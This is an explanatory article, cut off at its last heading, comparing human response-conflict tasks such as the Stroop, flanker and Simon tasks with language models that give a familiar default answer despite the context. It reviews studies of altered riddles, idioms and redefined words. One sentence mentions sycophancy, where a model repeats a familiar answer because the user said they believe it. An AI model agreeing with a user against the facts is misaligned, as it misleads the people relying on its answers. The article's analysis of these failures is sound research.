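# When default answers override context in language models: a comparison with response conflict in people

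## Conflict tasks in psychology and how a language model picks an answer

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It sometimes gives the familiar answer to a familiar-looking question even when the text calls for a different one. For instance, it may give the well-known solution to a riddle even though one detail of the riddle has been changed. People make a similar mistake, and psychologists have studied it since the 1930s with short, repetitive experiments called conflict tasks. Each item has one feature that participants must respond to and another that they must ignore. The experimenter chooses whether the two features point to the same response or to different ones.

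The ignored feature often triggers a *prepotent response*, a response that comes readily, even when it doesn't suit the task, because it has followed that kind of stimulus many times before. Reading is the usual example, because a literate adult has seen the letters r-e-d and thought "red" thousands of times but has hardly ever had a reason to name the colour of the ink.

### The Stroop task

The American psychologist John Ridley Stroop printed the names of colours in ink of a different colour and asked people to name the ink. When the word "red" appears in blue ink, the right answer is "blue", but "red" comes to mind first. In the experiment that made the task famous, reported in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (Stroop, 1935), 100 students named the ink colours of 100 such words and the colours of 100 plain squares. They took 63.3 seconds on average for the squares and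 110.3 seconds for the words, which is 74 percent longer, or nearly half a second extra per item.

The effect ran in only one direction. When 70 other students read the words aloud and ignored the ink, the clashing colours slowed them by 2.3 seconds per hundred words, too little to distinguish from chance. There are several competing theories of why words interfere more with naming colours than colours do with reading. Both results held in a rerun included in *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect* (MacLeod, 1991), a review of some 400 studies. Naming the inks took 102.3 seconds, compared with 59.8 for squares, and clashing colours did not reliably slow reading.

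Conflict in Stroop's experiment slowed people down but led to few uncorrected mistakes. He told people to correct their mistakes as they went, and he added a time penalty for each one they missed. The penalties raised the average time for the conflicting words only from 108.7 to 110.3 seconds. This slowing is hard to measure in a language model, which has no comparable response time.

Researchers now usually show one item at a time and measure each response time in milliseconds. In a 1972 experiment that MacLeod describes, a conflicting colour word slowed ink naming by 131 ms compared with an unrelated word, and a matching colour word sped it up by 63 ms. Stroop never used matching words, though textbooks sometimes say he did.

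### The flanker and Simon tasks

Barbara and Charles Eriksen introduced the flanker task in 1974. The participant responds to the symbol in the middle of a row and ignores its neighbours, the flankers. *Response Requirements Shape the Spatial Coding of Location-Specific Adjustments to Conflict Frequency* (Wühr and Heuer, 2026) describes a version in which the participant presses the right key for A or B and the left key for C or D. In the row AACAA, the middle letter is assigned to the left key, but all the flankers are assigned to the right key. The participant knows where to look, so the interference from the flankers does not come from searching for the target.

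Many laboratories use arrows instead, and ask which way the middle one points. *A dimensional investigation of error-related negativity (ERN) and self-reported psychiatric symptoms* reports results from 196 people, most of them students, on such a task. (The ERN is an electrical brain signal that follows a mistake.) Participants took 234 ms on average when the surrounding arrows agreed with the middle one and 296 ms when they disagreed, and errors rose from 3.6 to 15.6 percent. They answered very fast, and the conflict made them less accurate as well as slower, so their results are easier to compare with a model's than Stroop's are.

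The Simon task, named after the psychologist J. Richard Simon, creates a conflict between the position of a stimulus and the position of the correct key. Suppose people must press the left key for a blue square and the right key for a green one. They respond more slowly to a green square on the left of the screen than to one on the right, even though position is irrelevant to the instruction. In the first version, from 1969, people pressed a key according to the pitch of a tone, and were faster when the tone reached the ear on the same side as the correct key.

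The Simon effect tends to be modest. *Multiplicative priming of the correct response can explain the interaction* combined the Simon and flanker tasks, so each display had both a position and a set of flankers. A misleading position slowed responses by 53 ms when the flankers agreed with the target and by 30 ms when they did not. The 53 ms figure is the better estimate for a plain Simon task, because the flankers added no conflict. In the same experiment, misleading flankers slowed responses by 87 ms when the position was helpful and by 64 ms when it was misleading.

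The three tasks differ in where the misleading response comes from, although people often treat them as interchangeable. Wühr and Heuer point out that in the Stroop and Simon tasks it comes from associations that are heavily overlearned, or perhaps innate. In the letter version of the flanker task, the experimenter's instructions created the association only a few minutes earlier. Strictly speaking, then, the flankers in AACAA do not trigger a prepotent response, so the Stroop task is the closer analogy for a language model that falls back on a familiar answer.

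The source of the delay also differs between tasks. *A Hierarchical Model of Inhibitory Control* measured 181 ms of Stroop interference and 116 ms of flanker interference, and split each into a part caused by a clash between two features of the display and a part caused by a clash between a feature and the required response. The clash within the display accounted for 152 of the 181 ms in the Stroop task but only 16 of the 116 ms in the flanker task. Similar delays can evidently arise in different ways, so a person's result on one task is a poor guide to the mechanism behind another.

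### Congruent, incongruent and neutral items

An item is *congruent* if the prepotent response is right (the word "blue" in blue ink), *incongruent* if that response is wrong ("red" in blue ink), and *neutral* if it doesn't trigger that response (a blue square, or an unrelated word such as "friend" in blue ink). In flanker tasks, the same labels apply to the response that the neighbours call for. *Interference* is how much worse performance is on incongruent items than on one of the other two kinds. The numbers in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

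| Kind of item | Mean time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 600 ms | 2% |
| Neutral | 640 ms | 3% |
| Incongruent | 740 ms | 9% |

Interference is 740 − 640 = 100 ms and 6 percentage points of errors compared with neutral items, and 140 ms and 7 points compared with congruent items. The 140 ms combines 100 ms of slowing from the misleading feature with 40 ms of speeding from the matching one, which psychologists call facilitation. We could not separate the two effects without the neutral row. MacLeod complains that researchers leave out neutral items far too often. In one study he cites, people judged whether a voice was high or low in pitch while it spoke the word "high" or "low". They took 1,169 ms when word and pitch clashed and 1,031 ms when they matched, but nobody can say how much of the 138 ms difference was facilitation.

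The neutral item is hard to choose because the measured effects depend on it. The 1972 experiment that found 131 ms of interference and 63 ms of facilitation used unrelated words as the baseline, but it also included rows of Xs. With the Xs as the baseline, interference was 65 ms larger and the facilitation disappeared. In another study that MacLeod reports, people were slowest on incongruent words (777 ms), but even congruent words (645 ms) took them longer than Xs (541 ms).

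In a 1964 experiment by George Klein, people took about 44 seconds per card to name colours with no words present. Names of the colours in use added 37.5 seconds, names of other colours 18, and words associated with colours, such as "lemon" and "sky", 15.5. Common words with no link to colour still added 12 seconds, rare words 7.5, and unpronounceable strings of letters 5. These results suggest that some baselines are more neutral than others, so an interference score means little unless we know the baseline. Tests of language models have the same problem, because someone has to decide what the question would look like without the familiar cue.

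### From prompt to answer in a language model

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The text that it receives is the *prompt*. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of processing steps called *layers*, often several dozen of them. Each layer revises the numbers for a token, partly by drawing on the numbers for the tokens before it. The temporary numbers that appear along the way are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the model turns the activations at the end of the text into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

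$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It may always take the most probable token, or it may draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. This choice affects the error rate even when the model's calculation is identical. If the right answer has a probability of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.30, always taking the most probable token gives the right answer every time, while drawing at random gives that wrong answer in about three runs out of ten.

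The calculation draws on two sources. The first is the model's *weights*, billions of numbers set by training the model to predict enormous amounts of text and then training it further on instructions and tasks. The weights usually stay fixed while people use the model. They lead it to continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" even when the prompt doesn't give the answer. The second source is the prompt, which can contain facts that were not in the training text. Suppose someone writes a story in which France has moved its capital to Lyon, then asks for the capital of France in the story. The weights favour "Paris", but the story favours "Lyon". Both influences pass through the same layers and affect the same set of scores.

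Researchers usually report these preferences as *log-probabilities*, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, and smaller probabilities have more negative log-probabilities. The following numbers are also invented.

| Item | Right answer | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent: the story keeps the capital of France in Paris | Paris | 0.98 | −0.02 |
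| Neutral: the story has a made-up country with its capital at Lyon | Lyon | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Incongruent: the story moves the capital of France to Lyon | Lyon | 0.60 | −0.51 |

Interference against the neutral item is 0.30 in probability, or about 0.4 in log-probability. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.30 on the incongruent item, its log-probability is −1.20. The gap between the two answers is then 0.69, which is the logarithm of 2: "Lyon" is twice as probable as "Paris". This gap equals the difference between the two tokens' original scores, which is one reason for working in logarithms. Another is that an answer of several tokens has a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given the parts before it, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. (Longer answers therefore tend to get lower totals, and a fair comparison has to allow for that.)

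Log-probabilities also show the effect of a cue that makes an answer more likely but still rare. If a cue raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.0001 to 0.01, the model's answers will barely change, but the log-probability of "Paris" will rise by 4.6.

Many current models also generate text, called *thinking* or chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of thinking is added to the text that the model works from, and the layers run again for each one, so a model that thinks for a thousand tokens does far more computation than one that answers immediately. A line in the thinking affects the final answer just as the prompt does, whether it notes that the capital is Lyon in the story or asserts that the capital is Paris.

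### What takes the place of reaction time

A model has no reaction time in the human sense. Producing one token takes a standard model roughly the same amount of computation whether one answer dominates or two are nearly tied. The time on the clock depends on the hardware, the length of the text and how many other people are using the service. (Some services have a small model guess several tokens ahead for a large one to check, which makes predictable text come out faster, but that is a fact about the service more than about any competition between answers.)

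Researchers have to measure conflict in other ways. Errors are the simplest measure and the only one that needs no access to the model's internals, but they miss conflict when the model still answers correctly, and most of the conflict Stroop found in people was of this kind. Probabilities can reveal it, but not all developers make them available. With access to the activations, researchers can convert the numbers at a middle layer into token scores and see at which layer the right answer starts to score higher than the familiar one. Depth gives the order of events but is not equivalent to response time, because a person can wait a little longer before pressing a key, while an ordinary model cannot add a layer for a difficult item.

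The length of a model's thinking is the closest equivalent to a human delay, since it can grow with the difficulty of the item. But training can also make a model wordy, and many services let the user set how much thinking it does. If a model writes 400 tokens on an incongruent item and 200 on a neutral one, conflict may explain the difference, or the incongruent item may have had a longer story to process.

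A person who has just named the ink color of one word carries practice, fatigue and some memory of that word into the next item, but a model that receives each item in a fresh prompt normally carries nothing over. Researchers who want to know whether one item affects the next must therefore put both in the same prompt, where the model reads the earlier item and its answer as additional text.

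## What counts as a default answer overriding the context

Someone who says "red" to the word "red" in blue ink can normally see that the ink is blue. In a dark room they might make the same mistake because they couldn't see the ink at all. Wrong answers from a language model are open to the same doubt: the model may have taken in the context and given the familiar answer regardless, or it may have missed the context. Only a model that took in the context can commit an *override*. Four things have to be true:

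1. Training has given the model a default answer to this kind of question.
2. The context calls for a different answer.
3. The model has processed the relevant part of the context correctly.
4. The model gives the default answer anyway.

### Evidence for a default, a conflict and a matching error

The simplest way to find a model's default is to remove the context and ask again. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2026) does this with familiar phrases such as "spill the beans". The model reads about a warehouse that stores sacks of beans, then some unrelated filler, then a sentence in which an employee, Riley, spills the beans. It must choose between Riley revealing a secret and Riley dropping actual beans. Asking the same question without the warehouse shows which reading is the default. (The paper uses "override" in the opposite sense, to mean the context overriding the default.)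 Other researchers infer the default from a puzzle's fame. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), for instance, starts from puzzles that language models readily solve.

Someone also has to check that the context really calls for a different answer. He and colleagues gave their English items to two people who had not seen the models' answers, and both chose the intended meaning every time. Such checks matter because a small change can easily make a question unusable. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 450 altered versions of 90 competition maths problems. Only 34 remained after they removed problems that contradicted themselves, had no solution or kept their old answer. The context can call for a different answer without stating it. For example, someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash should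 drive, because the car has to be there.

Finally, an error counts as an override only if the wrong answer is the default one, so a slip in arithmetic does not count. He and colleagues offered only two options, so when the default was wrong, every error was the default answer. With open-ended answers, someone has to sort the errors. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) does this for questions that give a familiar operator a new meaning. Its categories separate responses that use the operator's usual meaning from those that answer a different question or drop a constraint halfway through the algebra.

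### Did the model process the context?

The hardest condition to establish is that the model processed the context correctly, and researchers often assume this because the fact was in the prompt. *When Models Ignore Definitions* counts an answer that uses an operator's usual meaning as a failure to suppress that meaning, although a model that had never processed the new definition would give the same answer.

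He and colleagues tested whether a model had processed the context by asking it a separate question about the setting. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro had the wrong default on 175 items. It identified the setting on 173 of them (98.9 percent) but chose the right reading on only 80.6 percent of the 175. On 33 of the 173 items, it still gave the default answer. Across all eight models, the phrase "cold feet" caused the most errors, 19. In each case the model chose the figurative meaning, even though its answer to the separate question correctly identified the setting, which called for the literal meaning.

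A model might identify the setting in one run and miss it in another, so He and colleagues also put both questions in the same prompt. DeepSeek V4 Pro then identified all 50 settings in every batch but misread four or five of the phrases. Even so, asking directly about the setting tells the model what to look for. A correct reply shows that the information was available, but the model may not have used it to interpret the phrase.

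Three of the eight models made no errors. They were the only three that He and colleagues ran at the provider's default settings, with thinking turned off for the other five. The models' error rates may therefore differ partly because their thinking settings did.

A model's written reasoning can show that it registered the context in the same run where it answered wrongly. Jang and colleagues had another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each output and judge whether they reflected the altered conditions of the problem. On 80 altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B registered the conditions in 96 percent of its runs with thinking on, but only 38 percent of those runs ended in the right answer. With thinking off, it registered them in 84 percent of runs and got 74 percent of those right.

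The remaining 62 percent of the thinking runs include wrong answers of every kind, so they cannot all be counted as overrides. A model can also mention a condition and then explain it away. One of the puzzles is about a pair of rabbits that are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model with thinking on reinterpreted this as temporarily infertile and produced the growing Fibonacci sequence from the original puzzle. The model clearly registered the words, but whether it processed them correctly is debatable. Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for the condition there instead of relying on what the model writes.

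### Other explanations for a familiar wrong answer

The easiest alternative explanation to test is that the model cannot solve the problem. If it still fails after researchers remove the problem's familiar names and wording, it probably cannot, and no default is needed to explain the error. Researchers can test whether the model misread the problem by asking it to restate the facts.

An ambiguous question may have several defensible answers, including the familiar one. Jang and colleagues found that some of their changes made questions ambiguous in this way, so they added instructions such as "find the simplest valid solution". *When Models Ignore Definitions* has a separate category for responses that commit to one interpretation without saying so.

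A model may also treat the change as a typing error. This can be reasonable, since a person who receives a famous riddle with one word missing may well answer the original. But models sometimes do it when the wording leaves little room for doubt. One of Jang and colleagues' puzzles states that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and a model dismissed the statement as a typo. Jang and colleagues also told Qwen3-32B that the altered maths problems contained no typing errors. Among runs in which the model registered the conditions of the competition problems, the share of right answers rose from 33 percent to between 38 and 45 percent, depending on how the statement was worded. Suspected typos may therefore explain some of the failures, but most remained.

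A model may also give the familiar answer because the user has said they believe it. Researchers call this kind of agreement sycophancy. If it is the cause, the error should disappear when researchers delete the user's opinion from the prompt.

### The surgeon who is the boy's father

In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash. The surgeon refuses to operate, saying the boy is "my son", and the solution is that the surgeon is his mother. Researchers at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York changed the text to say that the surgeon was the boy's father. In July 2025 they reported that some commercial models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother.

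These invented replies to the altered riddle would support different diagnoses.

| Reply | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| "The surgeon is his mother." | Override or misreading |
| "The text makes the surgeon his father. The answer is that she is his mother." | Override |
| "The text makes the surgeon a woman, so she is his mother." | Misreading |
| "I assume you meant the usual version, where the surgeon is his mother." | Suspected typing error |
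| "His mother", but only when the user has suggested it | Agreement with the user |
| "He is the boy's father and doesn't want to operate on his own child." | No error |

Researchers at Mount Sinai reported the plain answer "his mother", which doesn't show whether the model detected the change. Another of their cases looks more like misreading. They altered a dilemma about parents who refuse a blood transfusion for their child, so that the parents had already consented. Many models still recommended overriding the refusal. That advice assumes the parents refused, so the familiar story seems to have replaced the facts in the prompt.

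Real replies don't always fit the table. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside wrote a shorter version in which the speaker is "the emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father", and which asks "How is this possible?" In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, which answered that the boy must have two fathers. This is neither the riddle's usual solution nor the obvious answer. The reply took into account that the surgeon was male but still offered a twist, which the question may have encouraged. In one conversation, which Willison posted as simonw (2025), the reply also mentioned a man who died in the crash. Goodside's version has no crash, so that detail must have come from the original riddle.

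In another conversation, posted by simonw (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before solving it. It quoted that the surgeon was male and the boy's father, noted that this differed from the traditional riddle, and still proposed two fathers. It replied that there was no puzzle to solve only after several hints. Quoting the premises and noting the difference are better evidence that the model processed them correctly than a wrong answer alone would be.

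Such late corrections are weak evidence that the model had processed the fact all along. In the conversation that mentioned the crash, the user asked why the surgeon couldn't be the boy's dad, and the model immediately agreed. The user had supplied the answer, so the model may have used the hint to work it out or simply deferred to the user. A neutral question, such as what the text says about the surgeon, would be more informative.

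### Defaults without conflict

A model can also have a strong default when nothing in the prompt conflicts with it. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave four models logic puzzles with two to six valid solutions and asked them to solve each puzzle 32 times. On puzzles with six solutions, the most common solution made up 58 to 72 percent of a model's valid answers, compared with 26 percent under random choice. Different models often preferred the same solution.

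The models could still find the other solutions. When Hou and Tang added facts that ruled out all but one solution, the models gave the remaining one 95 to 100 percent of the time on average in the main set of puzzles. A default answer that a model drops when a fact rules it out is a preference rather than an override.

These preferences seem to depend largely on the order of the puzzle. The answers often matched a simple procedure of starting with the item that has the fewest options, trying its values in the order listed, and reporting the first complete solution. When Hou and Tang reversed the order of the values, the solution that this procedure now found first gained 42 to 49 percentage points.

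Hou and Tang made some of the puzzles by removing clues from 48 published ones that each had a single solution. If the models had memorised those solutions, they should have favoured them. When the order of presentation was shuffled, the three main models gave the published solution at a rate within 0.6 percentage points of a forecast that assumed no role for memory. They still gave their most common answers more often than the forecast predicted, so order doesn't fully explain the repetition. A model that repeats an answer is therefore not necessarily recalling it from training.

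Defaults can also change with the format of the reply. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) used 31 requests that have no single right answer, such as "Name a tree". It identified 144 cases in which a model repeatedly gave an answer other than the most popular one. Asking for the reply in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, significantly changed the model's answers in 76 of those cases (53 percent). When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never said "cerulean" in ordinary chat but said it every time in JSON. The most popular answers were more stable, and stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories.

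If researchers remove the context to measure the default answer in chat but then test the conflict in JSON, they may look for the wrong default answer.

### When the context displaces a correct answer

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by knowing the right answer but giving a wrong one because of something irrelevant or false in the prompt. One cause is *contextual entrainment*, a model's tendency to assign a higher probability to words that have already appeared in the prompt. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) showed that this also applies to whole sentences. For example, a model asked which country Tokyo is in is more likely to answer "Paris is part of France" if that sentence appeared in the prompt.

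Liu and Chu measured how an added sentence affected accuracy in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, and in versions of the same three trained further to follow instructions. The six models answered 74.1 percent of factual questions correctly with no added sentence, 55.9 percent after a true but irrelevant one, and 46.5 percent after a false one such as "Tokyo is part of France".

The irrelevant sentences are the cleaner test. A model that reads that Tokyo is part of France and then answers "France" may be treating the sentence as a premise, as it should in a story that moves the French capital to Lyon. An irrelevant sentence about Paris gives it no reason to answer "France". The effect of irrelevant sentences on accuracy varied widely between models. The basic version of Gemma-2-9B fell from 57.0 to 7.6 percent, while the instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B went from 80.8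 to 81.4. Copying was not the only cause of the drops, because the instruction-trained Gemma fell from 80.8 to 53.2 percent when the added sentence was its own earlier answer, which was usually right.

Liu and Chu traced much of the copying to 2 to 4 percent of the models' *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token to another. On average, a sentence in the prompt raised the log-probability of each of its tokens by 2.02, making each token about 7.5 times as likely. Switching off those heads reduced the increase to 1.11, which made each token about three times as likely. Switching off the same number of random heads made almost no difference.

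These errors do not meet the four conditions for an override, because the context does not call for a different answer. They do show that the prepotent response need not come from the weights. Training creates the general tendency to copy, but the prompt supplies the answer that the model copies. In this respect, an irrelevant sentence is more like the letters in a flanker task, which become associated with responses during the experiment, than like a Stroop word. A model that always gave the prompt more influence would therefore override the context less often but be easier to mislead.

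## Why one response is stronger than another

The printed word "red" triggers a response more strongly than red ink does, and the usual explanation is practice. Psychologists have a detailed account of how practice could do this. It suggests that the more firmly training has tied a cue to an answer in a language model, the more that answer should interfere when the context calls for another.

### Automaticity as a matter of degree

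In the 1970s many psychologists divided mental processes into automatic and controlled. Automatic processes are fast, need no attention and run whether or not the person wants them to, while controlled processes are slow, need attention and start only on purpose. If reading is automatic and colour naming is controlled, that would explain why Stroop found interference in only one direction. A word would interfere with naming its ink colour because people can't help reading it, while the colour would not interfere with reading because people name it only on purpose.

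Researchers turned this reasoning into a test. If one task is faster than another and disrupts it without being disrupted in return, the faster task is automatic and the slower one is controlled.

Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar showed in 1988 that this test can classify the same task both ways. They taught people a colour name for each of four unfamiliar shapes, such as "blue" for one and "green" for another. People practised on white shapes. In the test sessions, the shapes were coloured, and people named either the shape or the colour. The two names clashed when, for example, the shape called "blue" appeared in green.

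| Practice per shape | Effect of colours on naming shapes | Effect of shapes on naming colours |
|---|---|---|
| 72 trials (day 1) | Interference | None |
| 504 trials (day 5) | Interference | Interference |
| 2,520 trials (day 20) | Little or none | Strong interference |

On day 1, people named colours more than 100 ms faster than shapes, and colours interfered with shape naming but not the reverse. By the usual test, colour naming was automatic, although it looks controlled when it competes with word reading. By day 20, people named shapes slightly faster than colours, and shapes interfered with colour naming instead. MacLeod and Dunbar concluded that automaticity is a continuum, and that the effect of one task on another depends on how much people have practised each.

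A prepotent response doesn't have to be the first one ready. MacLeod and MacDonald, in *Interdimensional interference in the Stroop effect*, review two results that count against the simpler theory that the faster process finishes first and interferes with the slower one. In experiments that showed the colour before the word, even a head start of 400 ms did not make the colour interfere with reading. Dunbar and MacLeod (1984), in *A Horse Race of a Different Color*, printed words upside down and backwards. People then read the words considerably more slowly than they named the ink colours, yet the words interfered with colour naming almost as much as before.

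### A network with two pathways

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, replaced the two kinds of process with a single quantity, pathway strength. They built a small neural network, a program made of simple connected units, and trained it to do the Stroop task.

The network has one pathway for ink colours and another for words. Each starts with an input unit for red and one for green, and continues through a layer of intermediate units. Both pathways end at the same two output units, which stand for saying "red" and saying "green". Every unit beyond the inputs has an activation between 0 and 1. To find it, the program multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the strength of the connection, adds up the results, and puts the total $x$ through a curve:

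$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The curve is steep around $x = 0$ and nearly flat at both ends, so the same input changes a unit much more if the unit starts near zero than if it starts well below zero.

During training, the network receives a word or a colour, never both, and learns to activate the matching output. After each round, a method called backpropagation adjusts the connections to reduce the error. The two pathways are built alike, but words come up ten times as often as colours, so the connections in the word pathway grow stronger.

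A network like this would follow the word whenever word and colour clash. To prevent that, Cohen and colleagues added two *task-demand units*, one for "name the colour" and one for "read the word". Each intermediate unit has a fixed bias of −4, which keeps it almost switched off. The active task-demand unit adds 4 to every intermediate unit in its own pathway, which moves them to the steep part of the curve but provides no information about which colour is correct.

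After training, the connection from the red input to its intermediate unit has a strength of 2.63 in the word pathway and 2.20 in the colour pathway. Without help from a task-demand unit, the word unit's total is 2.63 − 4 = −1.37 and the colour unit's is 2.20 − 4 = −1.80. The formula gives these activations:

| Intermediate unit | Before the stimulus | After the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, when the task is colour naming | 0.50 | 0.90 |
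| Word, when the task is colour naming | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Colour, when the task is reading | 0.02 | 0.14 |

The ignored word therefore still passes on some activation, and more than an ignored colour does. The word pathway also has stronger connections from the intermediate units to the outputs, which widen the small gap between 0.20 and 0.14.

When the word "green" appears in red ink and the task is to name the ink colour, the colour pathway activates the "red" output, while activation leaking from the word pathway supports "green" and inhibits "red". Evidence for an output builds up in proportion to its lead over the other output, and the network answers when the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold. The leak reduces the lead of "red", so the network still answers "red" but takes longer. When the task is to read the word, the word pathway is stronger and the leak from the colour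 pathway is weaker, so the colour has little effect.

The network also produced less facilitation than interference, as people do, because the correct output is already near the top of its curve, where extra support raises it less than opposition lowers it. MacLeod and MacDonald doubt this explanation. They suspect that people sometimes read the word by mistake on congruent trials, where the mistake goes unnoticed because the word and the ink color give the same answer, and that these fast responses lower the average response time. In their experiments with bilinguals, "rouge" in red ink slowed people down when they had to say "red", although the word and the ink agreed in meaning.

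Cohen and colleagues then added a third pathway for shapes and gave it as many practice trials as MacLeod and Dunbar's participants had. The direction of interference reversed, as it had in people. Early in training, colour naming was resistant to interference from shapes, even though its connections were no stronger than when words had interfered with it. Interference therefore depends on a pathway's strength relative to its competitor. The attention needed also depends on this relative strength. To name colours equally well, the network needed a stronger task-demand signal against a conflicting word than against a barely practised shape.

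The network didn't match people perfectly. Halfway through training, shapes and colours interfered substantially with each other in people, but two equally strong pathways in the network interfered only a little. The network was also too slow at naming shapes at first. Cohen and colleagues fixed this by adding a slower, ready-made route to stand in for the deliberate strategies people use on a new task. They also set the task-demand signal themselves, although later researchers added a monitor to adjust it.

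### What the theory predicts for language models

Language models also learn by backpropagation, and their training data contains some pairings far more often than others. The analogy is loose, because they have no separate pathways for trained knowledge and for the prompt. But an instruction in the prompt works somewhat like a task-demand unit, because it has to make a weaker association win. If relative strength determines which response wins, interference should grow with prior strength. This could explain why a model that has memorised a riddle has trouble with an altered version.

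Studies of children suggest that interference may not always increase with reading skill. MacLeod reports that Stroop interference is very small in the first year of school, peaks in the second and third, and then declines into adulthood while reading keeps improving. *Stroop interference depends also on the level of automaticity* (2019) describes this pattern as an inverted U but notes that better readers are usually older, so reading skill may not be the cause.

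An experiment by Linnea Ehri and Lee Wilce avoids most of that problem. They taught first and second graders to read a set of words, then used those words as distractors while the children named pictures. Interference rose while the children were learning the words, and fell once further practice only made them read faster. By analogy, a model's most overlearned answers might not interfere the most.

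### Redefining "doctor" as "forest"

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, tested the prediction by giving familiar words new meanings. One prompt includes a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest", then asks for a word related to "doctor", using only the glossary. The right answer, called the target, is "forest". The distractor is "hospital", which fits the ordinary meaning of "doctor".

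Some words are more common than others, so a model might prefer "hospital" to "forest" for reasons that have nothing to do with doctors. Wang therefore wrote neutral versions in which a word with no strong link to either answer, such as "class", replaces "doctor" in both the definition and the question. The two possible answers stay the same. For any prompt $x$, with target $t$ and distractor $d$, the model's preference for the target is

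$$S(x) = \log P(t \mid x) - \log P(d \mid x)$$

Interference is the amount of this preference that the familiar word takes away:

$$\Delta = \text{average } S(x_{\text{neutral}}) - S(x_{\text{conflict}})$$

In the "doctor" example, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct's preference averaged 16.64 across six neutral words and was 8.03 with "doctor", so the interference is 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61.

On this logarithmic scale, a preference of 8.03 means that the model assigned "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital". With a neutral word, the ratio was about 17 million. The familiar meaning greatly reduced the preference for "forest", but "forest" remained far more probable, so this is interference without an override. Similarly, Stroop's students mostly named the right colour but took longer. Wang did not test what the models write when they answer freely.

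The full study used 176 redefinitions, each worded four ways: as the rule of a game, a glossary entry, a convention in a technical document, or an instruction for one passage. Wang gave them to 11 models with 1 to 9 billion weights, counting basic and instruction-trained versions separately. Average interference ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 across the 11 models, which means the familiar word typically made the target 4 to 15 times less probable relative to the distractor. The game-rule wording produced the most interference (3.15) and the technical-document wording the least (1.75).

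To measure prior strength, Wang asked the same question with no definition in the prompt and recorded how strongly the model preferred "hospital" to "forest". Interference was greater on items where this preference was stronger. After controlling for word frequency, prompt wording, redefinition type, model size and several other differences, each extra unit of prior strength was associated with 0.114 more units of interference.

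The slope of 0.114 is shallow. A model that completely ignored the definitions would have a slope of roughly 1, because all of its ordinary preference would carry over into the conflict prompt. Here, about a ninth carries over. If the ordinary preference for the distractor is 10 units stronger on one item than on another (a factor of about 22,000), the expected difference in interference is 1.14 units (a factor of about three). The slope is also less certain than its small p-value suggests. When Wang's analysis allowed for random differences between items and between models, the 95 percent interval ran from 0.01 to 0.21.

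### Antonyms and larger models

The relationship between prior strength and interference held for three of Wang's four types of redefinition.

| Type of redefinition | Example, with distractor | Items | Average interference | Slope for prior strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | "doctor" means "forest" (hospital) | 36 | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Word or name with several meanings | "jaguar" means "car" (animal) | 30 | 2.66 | 0.150 |
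| Technical term | "thread" means "process" (sewing) | 30 | 2.54 | 0.185 |
| Antonym | "small" means "big" (tiny) | 80 | 1.16 | 0.026 |

The slope for antonyms was too close to zero to distinguish from chance. This is a problem for the theory because Wang considers antonyms the closest analogue of the Stroop task. Antonyms also had the smallest average interference, whereas the human results would suggest the largest. In Klein's experiment, the names of other colours used in the task interfered most with colour naming. Antonyms are similarly related, since "big" and "tiny" belong to the same small set of size words, while "forest" and "hospital" have little in common.

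The wording of the question may be partly responsible. Wang asked for a synonym in the antonym items and for a related word in all the others. Another possibility is that "small" already brings "big" to mind, so the ordinary association both helps and opposes the new definition. Asking the same question for all four item types could separate the effect of the wording from that of the antonyms.

It's also unclear how far the results apply to larger models. None of the 11 has more than 9 billion weights, and all of them date from 2023 or 2024. In Wang's analysis, larger models had less interference, and instruction-trained models had 0.74 units less than basic ones, other things equal. But in the averages for individual models, the instruction-trained version had more interference than the basic one in both pairs with about 2 billion weights or fewer, and less in all three larger pairs. The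 instruction-trained Gemma-2-9B had the least interference overall, and its average on antonyms was slightly negative (−0.63), meaning the familiar word helped. The effect could be much weaker in today's leading models, but 11 small models are too few to tell.

Wang also compared associations that the models already had, whereas MacLeod and Dunbar created new ones and controlled how much practice each received. Words with strong associates may differ from other words in ways that the analysis didn't account for. A closer equivalent of the shape experiment would be to train copies of one model on an invented association for a word, each for a different length of time, then redefine the word and measure the interference.

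### Suppressing the wrong answer or strengthening the right one

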